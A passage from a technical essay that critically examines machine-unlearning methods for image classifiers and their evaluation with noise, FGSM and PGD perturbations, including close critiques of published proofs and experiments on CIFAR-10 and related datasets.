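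SCRUB uses distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, here the original model. The student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on retained images and to move away from them on forgotten ones. The objective doesn't specify what the student should output instead, or what it should do with altered copies. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB has an error rate on the forgotten images within three points of the retrained model's and doesn't relearn them within 30 epochs, but the membership attacker still recognises 93% of them as training data.

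Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks individual weights. It estimates each weight's importance to the forget set and to the retain set using Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. In the CIFAR-10 test, SSD changes a weight only if it is more than ten times as important to the forget set as to the retain set. For example, SSD multiplies a weight with importance values of 20 and 1 by 1/20, but leaves a weight with values of 9 and 1 unchanged. The forget set's influence can therefore survive if it is spread thinly over many weights.

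SSD can also remove too much. Hsu and colleagues do not report errors by class, but a rough calculation suggests that SSD damaged the model's recognition of airplanes in general. After SSD, the model misclassifies 3.51% of the 38,000 retained images, or about 1,330. If nearly all of these are airplanes, the error rate on the 2,000 retained airplanes is about 67%, close to the 66% on the forgotten ones. The drop of about six points in test accuracy is also consistent with this, since a tenth of the test images are airplanes.

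The remaining methods calculate a correction and apply it once. At the best weights for the retain set, the gradient of the retain loss is zero. Certified removal, the method of Guo and colleagues, starts from the original weights w₀, where this gradient is g, and uses a matrix H that describes how g changes as the weights change. If H were constant, the weights

w₀ − H⁻¹g

would bring the gradient to zero exactly. H is constant only for a quadratic loss, so for any other loss some error remains. And because Hsu and colleagues correct only the final layer, the features from the rest of the network stay as they were.

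NTK makes a similar correction to the whole network, using its linear approximation. On small CIFAR-5, the NTK model's retain and test accuracy match the original model's to two decimal places, at 99.93% and 95.37%. The main change is that it now gets 7 of the 100 forgotten images wrong. With noise of τ = 0.0314, it mislabels 21% of the copies, compared with 14% for the original model and 31% for the retrained one. This is the paper's clearest case of a method that moves the region only part of the way. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the higher-order terms that the linear approximation ignores. In class unlearning, the NTK model's retain accuracy falls to 25%, chance level for the four remaining classes. This is presumably because the required change is too large for the approximation.

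### Looking inside the network

Several recent studies of class unlearning compare the internal features of unlearned and retrained models. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, use a linear probe, which is a new linear classifier trained on the features of a network whose other weights stay fixed. If the probe can identify the forgotten class, the features still separate it from the others. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class when each method removes one class:

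| Model | CIFAR-10, model's own output (%) | CIFAR-10, probe (%) | CIFAR-100, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 75.00 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 77.35 | 85.20 |
| Gradient descent on the retain set | 47.67 | 89.71 | 73.80 |
| Random labels | 0.00 | 92.49 | 79.00 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 72.40 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 67.20 |

The "random labels" method fine-tunes the model on the forgotten images with random labels attached. The resulting model never predicts the forgotten class, but the probe identifies that class almost as well as it does in the original model. Gao and colleagues explain this as a misalignment between features and classifier. In a well-trained network, the features of each class cluster around a mean, and the final layer's weights for the class point in the direction of that mean. After unlearning, the features of the forgotten class still form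 a cluster, but the weights for that class no longer point at it.

The retrained model is the right comparison for these scores too. It never trained on the forgotten class, but the probe still reaches 77% on CIFAR-10, because features that separate the other nine classes also help with a tenth. On CIFAR-100, the probe does better on the retrained model than on the original. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a model retains anything it learned from the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, the random-label model and the one fine-tuned on the retain set have more separable features than the retrained model, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ do not.

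Changing a single number can also stop a model from naming a class. The final layer calculates a score for each class and adds a constant, the bias, and the model chooses the class with the highest total. If the bias for "cat" is low enough, no picture gets that label, whatever the features contain. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found that several methods make the bias of the forgotten class strongly negative. This would be of little use in sample unlearning, because the same bias applies to the retained images of the class.

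*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) measures how closely the features of unlearned models match those of ten retrained models. It uses centred kernel alignment, which compares which images each network treats as similar and equals 1 for a perfect match. On the forgotten class of CIFAR-10, another retrained model scores 0.800 and the original model, before unlearning, scores 0.580. Models unlearned with SSD and SCRUB score 0.603 and 0.517. The SCRUB model never predicts the forgotten class, but by this measure its features are less like a retrained model's than the original model's are.

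It is less clear how much of this applies to individual examples. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (Xiao et al., 2025) describes "pseudo-convergence", where a model's outputs resemble a retrained model's but traces of the forgotten data remain. The paper's attack is up to 1.90 times as accurate as earlier ones at inferring the membership of whole classes, but only up to 1.12 times as accurate for individual samples.

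Differences in features are indirect evidence of residual knowledge, because two networks can have different features and still give the same label to every image, including altered copies. Leftover features could plausibly cause a model to label altered copies of a forgotten image correctly, but only tests on such copies can show whether it does.

### Does a formal guarantee rule this out?

Hsu and colleagues argue that residual differences persist even if an unlearning method satisfies the (ε, δ) guarantee. They offer two propositions, both of which depend on a lemma about rare models. As before, U is the model that unlearning produces and R the one that retraining produces. Let Z be the set of models that are more than e^(2ε) times as likely to come from unlearning as from retraining. If Z has any probability at all, then

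Pr[U ∈ Z] > e^(2ε) · Pr[R ∈ Z], by the definition of Z, and

Pr[U ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ Z] + δ, by the guarantee.

Together these give Pr[R ∈ Z] < δ/(e^(2ε) − e^ε), so such models are rare. The same reasoning applies to models that are much more likely to come from retraining. The lemma's conclusion is that a model belongs to either group with probability at most

2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 0.00003, or one in 31,600.

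Proposition 1 concerns attacks. Let g(h) be the altered copy that an attack on model h produces from a fixed image. The claim is that, with probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), every set S of possible images satisfies one of these:

Pr[g(m) ∈ S] ≤ e^(−2ε) · Pr[g(a) ∈ S], or

Pr[g(m) ∈ S] ≥ e^(2ε) · Pr[g(a) ∈ S].

The attack's results on the two models would differ by a factor of at least e^(2ε), or about 7.4 for ε = 1.

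The lemma gives an upper limit on the probability of a rare event, but the proposition treats that limit as the exact probability. Exact retraining is a good test of this step. If the unlearning method retrains from scratch, U and R have the same distribution and satisfy the guarantee for every ε and δ, including ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. No model is then more likely under one procedure than under the other, so the probability of the event is 0.

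The proposition also fails for a simpler reason. If S is the set of all images, both probabilities are 1 because both attacks always produce an image, so neither inequality can hold when ε is above zero. The proof instead compares how likely the two procedures are to produce one particular model h. That likelihood can differ by a factor of e^(2ε) for a few rare models, but this difference does not involve attacks.

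The factor 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)) also falls as ε grows, although one would expect a lower limit on how much the models differ to rise as the guarantee gets weaker. With δ = 0.00001, it falls from 0.002 at ε = 0.01 to 0.00003 at ε = 1, and approaches 2δ, or 0.00002, as ε grows further. Hsu and colleagues describe 2δ as an upper bound that the probability of disagreement approaches, but it is the smallest value the factor can take. They also write that the factor becomes zero when ε and δ do. They set δ = kε, let ε shrink to zero and give the limit as 0, but the correct limit is 2k. With k = 1, the factor would approach 2, which is too large to be a probability.

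### How a region of disagreement spreads

Proposition 2 is about disagreement near an image, and it uses a geometric result called the isoperimetric inequality. Hsu and colleagues scale every image to length 1, so that all images lie on the surface of a sphere with d dimensions of space around it. Take any region that covers at least half of this surface, and add every point within a distance τ of the region. The enlarged region covers at least

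1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)τ²/2)

of the sphere. The inequality takes its name from the classic problem of enclosing the most area with a given perimeter. On a sphere, a hemisphere is the shape that grows least, so the formula is safe for any other region of at least that size.

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, extending the northern hemisphere by 0.1 raises its share of the surface from 50% to only 55%. The effect is far stronger on a sphere with 3,072 dimensions, the number in a CIFAR-10 image. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, in size. One of these coordinates is the point's height above or below the equator, so almost the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. Extending a hemisphere by 0.06 therefore makes it cover at least 99.7% of the sphere.

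A distance of 0.06 is realistic for a slightly altered image. A grey image with every value at 0.5 has length 27.7, and noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 moves it by about 1.74, or 6% of its length.

Proposition 2 assumes that the unlearned and retrained models agree on at most half of the sphere. It then states that, with probability at least

[2δ/(1 − e^(−ε))] · {1 − O[√(π/8) · exp(−2ε − (d − 1)τ²/2)]},

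the models disagree on the image x itself or on some image within τ of it. The O means that the expression after it is correct up to a constant multiple. The part in curly brackets is at most 1, so for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the guaranteed probability of disagreement is at most about 0.00003. Hsu and colleagues call this disagreement inevitable. Across 2,000 forgotten images, it would amount to an expected 0.06 images.

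The assumption that two models disagree on at least half of the sphere is much stronger than the conclusion. If it holds, a random point has at least a 50% chance of being one where they disagree, and at least a 99.7% chance of being within 0.06 of one. This follows from geometry alone, whatever the values of ε and δ. Hsu and colleagues write that the assumption is easy to satisfy with more than two classes. Two models that assigned ten labels at random would satisfy it, because they would agree on only a tenth of the sphere. But trained models do not assign labels at random, and near the forgotten CIFAR-10 images the original and retrained models agree on 74% to 90% of noisy copies.

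The step that brings in ε and δ is also flawed, because it relies on another lemma whose proof wrongly assumes that any two different models always give different labels to x. The original and retrained CIFAR-10 models have different weights, but they give the same label to 90% of the unaltered forgotten images. The lemma also treats the upper limit on how often rare models occur as their actual frequency, as in Proposition 1.

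The geometric argument still works if the two models disagree on less than half of the sphere. If they disagree on only 1% of it, extending that region by about 0.04 covers half the sphere, and extending it by a further 0.06 covers nearly all of it. So if two models disagree on any substantial share of the sphere, most points on it are close to a disagreement. But most points on the sphere look like random noise, and photographs of airplanes occupy a tiny part of it, so the points close to a disagreement need not include any photographs. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the sphere is a strong assumption and point to a version of the inequality for the unit cube, where pixel values lie, but uniformly chosen points in the cube also look like noise.

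These objections come from working through the printed proofs, and apparently no published reply or correction addresses them. Hsu and colleagues had posted only one version of the preprint by February 2026, and the conference's page for the paper listed no erratum in May.

### What the guarantee does limit

The (ε, δ) guarantee does restrict residual knowledge on average. For any set of noisy copies chosen before training, it limits how much the probability of labelling each copy correctly can differ between unlearned and retrained models, and the same limit applies to the average over the set. If retrained models label 50% of the copies correctly on average, then with a very small δ, unlearned models must label between 45% and 55% correctly for ε = 0.1, and between 18% and 82% for ε = 1. With a small ε, unlearned models therefore can't consistently label many more copies of the forgotten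 images correctly than retrained models do.

But this limit applies to distributions of models, so one unlearned model and one retrained model can still disagree on some nearby images, and an attack can search for those images. Two separately retrained models may also disagree, and the guarantee limits how much the comparison between an unlearned and a retrained model can differ from the comparison between those two. The limit is hard to apply to the experiments by Hsu and colleagues, who list settings such as a noise level of 0.03 and a step size of 0.1 for noisy gradient descent, but give no value of ε for the network they test.

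## Why does a computed perturbation reach further than random noise of the same size?

Suppose an unlearned model mislabels a forgotten picture of an airplane but would still recognise some altered copies of it. A tester's chance of finding one of those copies depends largely on the direction in which they change the pixels. Gaussian noise changes the pixels in a random direction, while FGSM and PGD calculate a direction from the model's gradient. A linear model shows why the direction matters so much for an image made of 3,072 numbers.

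Suppose the model outputs "airplane" when the score w · x + b is positive. Adding a perturbation η to the input x changes the score by w · η, which is the sum of each pixel value's change multiplied by its weight.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, these contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A true-label FGSM step of size ε instead moves every value in the direction that raises the score, so no contributions cancel and the score rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

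Suppose ε = σ. For two inputs with weights 3 and 4, the noise typically shifts the score by 5σ and FGSM shifts it by 7ε, so FGSM has a small advantage. The advantage grows with the number of inputs, d. If all the weights have the same magnitude a, the noise shifts the score by aσ√d and FGSM shifts it by aεd. The ratio of FGSM's shift to the noise's is then √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR image. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio is √(2d/π), or about 44. The ratio is smaller when a few weights dominate. It is 10 if the score depends equally on 100 pixel values, and 1, meaning no advantage, if the score depends on a single value.

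Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each input, so the shift it permits in a linear model's output grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They tested FGSM on logistic regression, a linear classifier on which no attack within the same limit can do more damage. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

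### A boundary at distance 0.3

Dividing a shift in the score by ‖w‖₂ gives the distance moved towards the decision boundary. For Gaussian noise, this distance has a standard deviation of σ, whatever the number of pixels. For FGSM with normally distributed weights, the distance is about 44ε.

Now place the forgotten picture 0.3 away from the region where the model recognises it. Noise with σ = 0.03 would need a ten-standard-deviation draw to get there, so a batch of 100 copies will miss. FGSM with ε = 0.03 moves 1.33 towards the boundary, more than four times as far as necessary. The same calculation for other distances gives:

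| Distance to the recognised region | Share of noisy copies inside it (σ = 0.03) | Copies needed for one expected hit | Smallest FGSM step that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 16% | 6 | 0.0007 |
| 0.07 | 1% | 100 | 0.0016 |
| 0.15 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million | 0.0034 |
| 0.30 | 8 × 10⁻²² % | 10²³ | 0.0068 |

The FGSM step in the last row changes each pixel by less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. Random noise would need a σ of about 0.13, or 33 brightness steps, to push one noisy copy in 100 across the same boundary.

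A computed perturbation reaches further because of its direction. Noise that adds +0.03 or −0.03 to each value with equal probability changes every value by exactly as much as FGSM does. If all the weights have equal magnitude, reaching a boundary at 0.3 requires the right sign on about 59% of the values. FGSM gets every sign right, while random signs are right 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points, so 59% is again ten standard deviations away.

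Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network to recognize handwritten digits with FGSM examples and, as a control, another with coin-toss noise of ±ε. The first got 17.9% of FGSM examples wrong, while the second got 86.2% wrong, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained with neither. They argued that random noise has an average effect of zero along any fixed direction, so it rarely produces a difficult training example.

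### How far one must go in a random direction

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compare how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes with the shortest distance to the boundary. For linear classifiers, they prove that the random distance is longer by a factor of about √d. Their result extends a relation for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (2018) finds the same scaling for Gaussian and uniform noise, provided the linear classifier's weights are also random.

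The factor √d is approximate because some random lines point much more directly towards the boundary than others. For a flat boundary 0.3 away in 3,072 dimensions, half of all random lines cross it only after a distance of at least 25, which is nearly the distance from a uniformly grey picture to a black one.

Fawzi and colleagues also study an intermediate case, where the attacker can choose the best direction only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The smallest perturbation in this subspace that changes the classifier's decision is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one overall. If m is one hundredth of d, it is only about ten times as large.

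If we add 100 random noise patterns with σ = 0.03 to an image one at a time, they will all miss a boundary 0.3 away. But the patterns span a 100-dimensional subspace, and by the result above, the shortest route to the boundary within that subspace is 0.3 × √(3,072/100), or about 1.66. Each noise pattern is also about 1.66 long, so a suitable combination of the patterns would just reach the boundary while being no longer than any one of them. Finding that combination requires information about how each pattern changes the score, which we can get from a gradient but not from a count of correct labels.

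Experiments on four trained networks fit the formula closely. Two of the networks classified ImageNet photographs, one CIFAR-10 images and one handwritten digits. On average, the routes that Fawzi and colleagues found were at most 10% longer than √(d/m) predicts, even in subspaces with one hundredth of the dimensions. The averages cover only subspaces of at least that size, so they test the case of a single random direction less directly.

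### What changes in a curved network

A deep network has a different gradient at each image, and its boundaries can curve. Fawzi and colleagues extend their proof to curved boundaries by limiting how sharply they curve, which they measure by the radius of the balls that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. For a single random direction and a CIFAR boundary at distance 0.3, this radius must be at least 4,600. The space of possible CIFAR images is 55 across from corner to corner, so the proof covers random noise only when the boundary is almost flat. The √d relation may hold without that condition, but the evidence for this is experimental.

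Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, provide some of these. They use the linear model's relation between noise and distance, rearranged to give the distance:

distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(share of noisy copies the model gets wrong).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If a model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error should be only 0.23 from the image, although the noisy CIFAR copies lie about 5.5 away. The researchers found the noise level that produced 1% errors for each test image, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the linear prediction.

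The same geometry applies to a forgotten image that the model mislabels, except that the perturbation now has to reach a correct label. If the model labels even a few noisy copies correctly, there is probably another correctly labelled copy much closer to the image. A batch with no correct labels is less informative. With σ = 0.03 and a flat boundary, 100 misses suggest that the region where the model labels the image correctly is more than about 0.06 away, but it could be 0.1 or 10 away.

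The linear formula can also fail badly. Suppose that unlearning has changed the model only near the forgotten picture, so that it mislabels everything within a distance of 1 and recognises everything beyond. At σ = 0.03, the nearest recognised copy is 33 standard deviations away, so the formula predicts that noise will never produce one. In fact, nearly every noisy copy lies about 1.66 from the picture, where the model recognises it. The formula errs in the other direction if the recognised region is a small pocket, which noise will miss even if its edge is close.

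Real networks show milder exceptions. In one ImageNet example from Ford and colleagues, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246 from a picture of a panda, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different error, "indri", at only 0.024. Training can also change the relationship. For CIFAR-10, training on noisy images had more effect on errors in noise, and training on adversarial examples had more effect on the distance to the nearest error. On handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network resisted small attacks better but did no better in noise. A low success rate under one kind of perturbation is therefore weak evidence of the success rate under the other, especially after training aimed at one of them.

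Researchers also dispute what the linear account explains. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the account as generally accepted at the time and proposes an alternative based on how the boundary tilts relative to the data. This dispute mostly doesn't affect the calculation above, which takes the distance to the boundary as given. The calculation explains why FGSM reaches further than noise, but not why a trained network has a boundary only 0.2 or 0.3 from an ordinary photograph.

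### Why repeated gradients help

FGSM's single step works well if the score changes almost linearly along that step. Goodfellow and colleagues found nearly straight segments when they plotted a digit network's scores along the FGSM direction. They argue that common network components, such as rectified linear units, are designed to be nearly linear because this makes training easier. But these units switch on and off as the image changes, and each switch can change the gradient.

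An invented example with two pixels shows the problem. Let u and v be their changes, each limited to between −1 and 1, and let the score be

3u + v − 4uv.

The model recognises the image if the score exceeds 2. At the starting point, where both changes are zero, raising either pixel increases the score. FGSM raises both to the limit, but the last term then cancels the gain and the score returns to zero. PGD with steps of 0.5 checks the gradient again along the way:

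| Step | u | v | Score | Direction of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | Raise u, raise v |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Raise u, lower v |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Keep u at its limit, lower v |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 4.5 | Keep u at its limit, lower v |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 6 | None: both are at their limits |

After one step, the gradient for v has changed sign, so PGD reverses direction on that pixel and reaches a recognised image on its second step. If the score were linear, the gradient would never change, and PGD would end at the same point as FGSM.

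PGD benefits from these corrections only if its steps are small enough. Hsu and colleagues use steps of 2/255, or about 0.0078, at every radius. At a radius of 0.0031, the smallest positive noise level in their disagreement tables, each value has a range of only 0.0062. One step moves a value from anywhere in that range to one end, so PGD can only jump between the two ends. PGD may still find a recognised copy, but it cannot follow a gradual change in the gradient as it can at larger radii.

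PGD can also miss errors because some defences against adversarial examples make a model's gradients almost vanish without removing the errors. Ford and colleagues tested several such defences with Gaussian noise and found no improvement over an ordinary model. Noise needs no gradient, so it can reveal that a failed attack was uninformative. An unlearned model with very small gradients around the forgotten images would also need to be tested with noise.

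### How much is recognised, and whether anything is

Testing with random noise estimates how much of the neighbourhood a model recognises, weighted by the noise distribution, while an attack searches for any recognised point within a set distance. Ford and colleagues draw the same distinction for errors, between the volume of the error region and whether an error exists within a given distance.

Ratios from the two methods can therefore differ even when both methods work perfectly. In this invented example, both models are linear and mislabel the forgotten picture. The table shows how far each model is from labelling it correctly and what happens at τ = 0.03. For simplicity, the true-label FGSM step for each model is computed from that model's own gradient, whereas Hsu and colleagues' tests used the unlearned model's gradient.

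| Distance, unlearned | Distance, retrained | Noisy copies recognised, unlearned / retrained | Attacked copy recognised, unlearned / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.03 | 46% / 16% | Yes / yes |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0% / 0% | Yes / yes |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0% / 0% | Yes / no |

The first pair has the same distances as the earlier linear example. Noise again gives a ratio of 2.9, but the attack gives 1 because it easily reaches both regions. Neither method separates the middle pair. For the last pair, the noise ratio is undefined (0/0), but the attack shows a clear difference. With 100 copies, noise can be used to compare distances up to about 0.07, while the attack only shows whether a distance is below or above 1.33.

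In ordinary networks, many boundaries lie well below 1.33. Ford and colleagues changed a network's classification of one CIFAR-10 image to "frog" by moving the image only 0.159. At a radius of 0.03, a true-label attack may therefore succeed on both an unlearned and a retrained model, so a ratio near 1 would not be evidence that they classify similar shares of the neighbourhood correctly. A smaller radius could separate the two models. In the middle row, a radius of 0.01 would reach a distance of 0.44, enough for the attack to succeed on the unlearned model but not the retrained one.

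Repeating PGD 100 times does not estimate what share of the nearby images a model recognises. For a linear model, ten steps of 2/255 at a radius of 0.03 end at the same corner from every random starting point, so the model recognises either all 100 copies or none. In a nonlinear network, the searches may end at different points, and the count measures how often the search succeeds. In that case, a ratio of 1.6 would not mean that the unlearned model recognises 60% more of the nearby images.

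The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the result for spheres, gives one firm connection between the two measurements, however much the boundary bends. It limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from a region that noise sometimes hits. If 1% of copies with σ = 0.03 get the correct label, at least half of the copies are within 0.07 of a recognised image. This is a reason to start a search from noisy copies as well as from the picture itself. As the dent example shows, the inequality does not guarantee that a recognised image lies equally close to the picture.

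### Equal τ is not equal size

Hsu and colleagues describe noisy copies with an ℓ₂ ball of radius τ but generate them with a standard deviation of τ, and for FGSM and PGD they use τ as the ℓ∞ limit. The table compares these three meanings of τ = 0.03 for a CIFAR image, ignoring clipping and assuming bell-curve weights for the last column:

| Alteration | Largest change to one value | Straight-line length | Movement towards a flat boundary |
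|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.03 | About 0.11 | 1.66 | Typically 0.03, in either direction |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ limit 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 1.33 |
| Random point in an ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.03 | About 0.002 | 0.03 | Typically 0.0005, in either direction |
| Best attack in an ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.03 | About 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 moves an image about 55 times as far as the edge of an ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.03. This distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.02 across noisy copies, so in practice none of them fall inside the ball. Points drawn from inside the ball would barely alter the image, and rounding to whole brightness steps would erase nearly all of the changes. Even the best attack confined to the ball could not reach a boundary 0.3 away.

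The noise also exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, because the chance that all 3,072 values stay within it is about 1 in 10⁵⁰⁹. To keep the largest change near 0.03, σ would have to fall to about 0.008. The noise would then typically move the image only 0.008 towards or away from the boundary, and FGSM's advantage would rise from a factor of 44 to about 160.

At equal τ, Gaussian noise and FGSM have nearly the same ℓ₂ length, and the noise's largest changes to individual pixels are bigger. FGSM's greater reach in the linear model therefore cannot come from a larger perturbation. But the curves for Gaussian noise and PGD cover different sets of images at each τ, so their heights are not directly comparable. Noise that changes each pixel by +τ or −τ at random would be a better control, since it matches FGSM in both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ size and differs only in the choice of signs.

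## Does recovering a label prove that the model remembered?

PGD can find a correctly labelled copy close to a forgotten image even if the model has never trained on that image. The clearest evidence comes from *Verifying Robust Unlearning* (Xuan and Li, 2025), which tested both retrained and unlearned models with its own PGD attack, UMA, which steers a model towards the original model's output. Xuan and Li used ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and chose the forgotten images at random, taking 5,000 each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 10,000 from Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The table gives the percentage of forgotten images that each model labels correctly before and after an attack with a limit of 8/255.

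| Model | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after | Tiny-ImageNet, before | Tiny-ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.78 | 99.98 | 72.72 | 99.92 | 60.17 | 99.97 |
| Gradient descent on the retain set | 98.02 | 99.98 | 96.44 | 99.96 | 85.42 | 99.99 |
| Random labels | 91.88 | 99.96 | 86.04 | 99.98 | 72.88 | 99.99 |
| SalUn | 93.48 | 100 | 88.72 | 99.94 | 66.99 | 99.99 |

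On CIFAR-10, the retrained model gets 311 of the 5,000 forgotten images wrong before the attack and one wrong afterwards. On CIFAR-100, the numbers are 1,364 and four. This model never trained on these images, so the attack cannot be recovering a memory of them.

The attack misleads membership inference in the same way. Before the attack, the membership attacker wrongly classifies 86% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images as training data of the retrained model, already a very high error rate. After the attack, it classifies 98% of them as training data, about the same as for the original model, which was trained on them.

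Xuan and Li conclude that every method has limited robustness, that retraining performs best but is still not robust enough, and that attackers can undo unlearning by making the model recognise the images again. The results after the attack give little support to the claim that retraining performs best. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model gets four images wrong and the SalUn model three, and the gap on Tiny-ImageNet is similarly small. On CIFAR-10, the random-label model has the lowest accuracy. An attack on a retrained model also cannot undo its unlearning, because retraining is the standard that unlearning tries to match.

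Xuan and Li give a better explanation elsewhere in the paper, which is that neural networks generalise, so a model can produce the forgotten information without having trained on it. They recommend comparing each unlearned model with a retrained one to identify weaknesses that come from unlearning itself. In this experiment, there is almost no difference between them. The unlearned models may still have retained something, but an attack that succeeds on nearly every image cannot detect it. An image that needs a change of 1/255 in one model and 7/255 in the other counts as recovered in both.

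### When the forget set is a whole class

Class unlearning gives a very different result. Here Xuan and Li removed one class from CIFAR-10, five from CIFAR-100 and ten from Tiny-ImageNet, and repeated the unlearning with ten random seeds. The method called ℓ₁-sparse fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero. The figures are again percentages of forgotten images labelled correctly, with a limit of 8/255:

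| Model | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after | Tiny-ImageNet, before | Tiny-ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random labels | 0 | 5.82 | 3.20 | 51.53 | 2.09 | 99.78 |
| SalUn | 0 | 7.13 | 4.13 | 61.57 | 5.95 | 99.98 |
| ℓ₁-sparse | 0 | 98.30 | 1.30 | 99.77 | 45.99 | 99.99 |

The retrained model stays at zero even when the limit is 16/255. It presumably still has an output for the forgotten class, but none of its training images had that label, so training kept the output low. Xuan and Li reasonably take this contrast as evidence that the weakness comes from the unlearning methods. The original model learned when to use the label "airplane" only from the forgotten images, so if an attack can steer an unlearned model back to that label, the model has probably kept some of what it learned from them.

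The model may not have retained much about the forgotten images. PGD can often make a network label a picture of a cat "airplane" if the network still uses that label, and the attack doesn't depend on the network retaining information about a particular airplane picture. A useful control would be to attack pictures of cats and measure how often the unlearned model labels them "airplane". If the attack works as well on cats as on the forgotten airplanes, it shows that the model still uses the label, but not that it retains anything specific to the forgotten pictures. Xuan and Li's classification results cover only the forgotten images.

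The results also vary a lot between runs. SalUn's 7.13% on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 9.59 points, so a single run could make the method look almost perfect or several times worse than average.

### The direction of the attack

The meaning of a correct answer depends on which way the attack was pushing. For a forgotten airplane, the possibilities are:

| Attack | Direction | If the model labels the attacked copy "airplane" |
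|---|---|---|
| True-label | Towards "airplane" | The correct label is reachable within the radius |
| Wrong-label | Towards another label, such as "frog" | The correct label survived an attempt to replace it with "frog" |
| Untargeted | Away from "airplane" | The correct label survived an attempt to replace it with any other |

A model may get 95% of copies right after a true-label attack because the attack is strong. The same score after a wrong-label or untargeted attack means that the model's correct answers are unusually stable around those images. This could be because the model was trained on them, since training tends to push the decision boundary away from an image, but the images could also be easy or the attack weak.

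A true-label attack is most informative about images that the model gets wrong, because the model already gives the others their true label without any change. In Xuan and Li's CIFAR-10 test, the retrained model got only 311 of the 5,000 images wrong. Wrong-label and untargeted attacks are informative about the images that the model gets right.

A true-label attack also cannot reveal the correct label, because the attacker must already know it to run the attack. The attack shows how small a change to the image is enough to make the model predict that label. Someone who did not know the label could run a separate attack towards each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels and see which needs the smallest change. Any measure of the smallest change means little without a retrained model for comparison.

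### Which direction did Hsu and colleagues use?

Hsu and colleagues call a copy near a forgotten image "vulnerable" if the unlearned model still labels the copy correctly. Finding such copies means reducing the loss for the correct label, which is a true-label attack. But they explain that their attack software is designed to increase a loss, so they instead choose a random wrong label and look for a copy that increases the loss for that label.

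This pushes the image away from the wrong label, but not necessarily towards the correct one. For example, an unlearned model might give a forgotten airplane a probability of 0.90 for "bird" and 0.05 each for "airplane" and "frog". If the random wrong label is "frog", the gradient that increases the loss for "frog" gives the score for "bird" 18 times the weight of the score for "airplane", so the search will mostly make the model more confident in "bird". If the model were already confident in "airplane", the search would mostly increase that confidence instead. The method therefore resembles a true-label attack only on images that the model already recognises, where such an attack is least needed.

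A conventional attack with a random wrong label would instead push the image towards "frog". The training procedure does not resolve the question because its two descriptions conflict. In the text, RURK flips the sign of its penalty and trains the model to give altered copies the wrong label, but the printed algorithm keeps the original sign and uses the forgotten image's own label.

All of this describes the copies used for training. For the copies used to measure r, Hsu and colleagues say only that the FGSM and PGD attacks are targeted. They link to public code for the methods they compare with RURK, but apparently not for their own experiments.

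Their results also leave unclear whether the PGD attack pushed copies towards the true label or a wrong one. On small CIFAR-5, they report that r stays near 1 at every radius under PGD for six of the unlearning methods. A successful wrong-label attack would have driven both the unlearned model's correct answers and r towards zero, unless it worked equally well on the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, however, r for the RURK model falls below 1 as the attack radius grows. A successful true-label attack could not produce that, because the unlearned model would label nearly every copy correctly and r would be at least about 1.

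### An attack works best on the model that supplied the gradient

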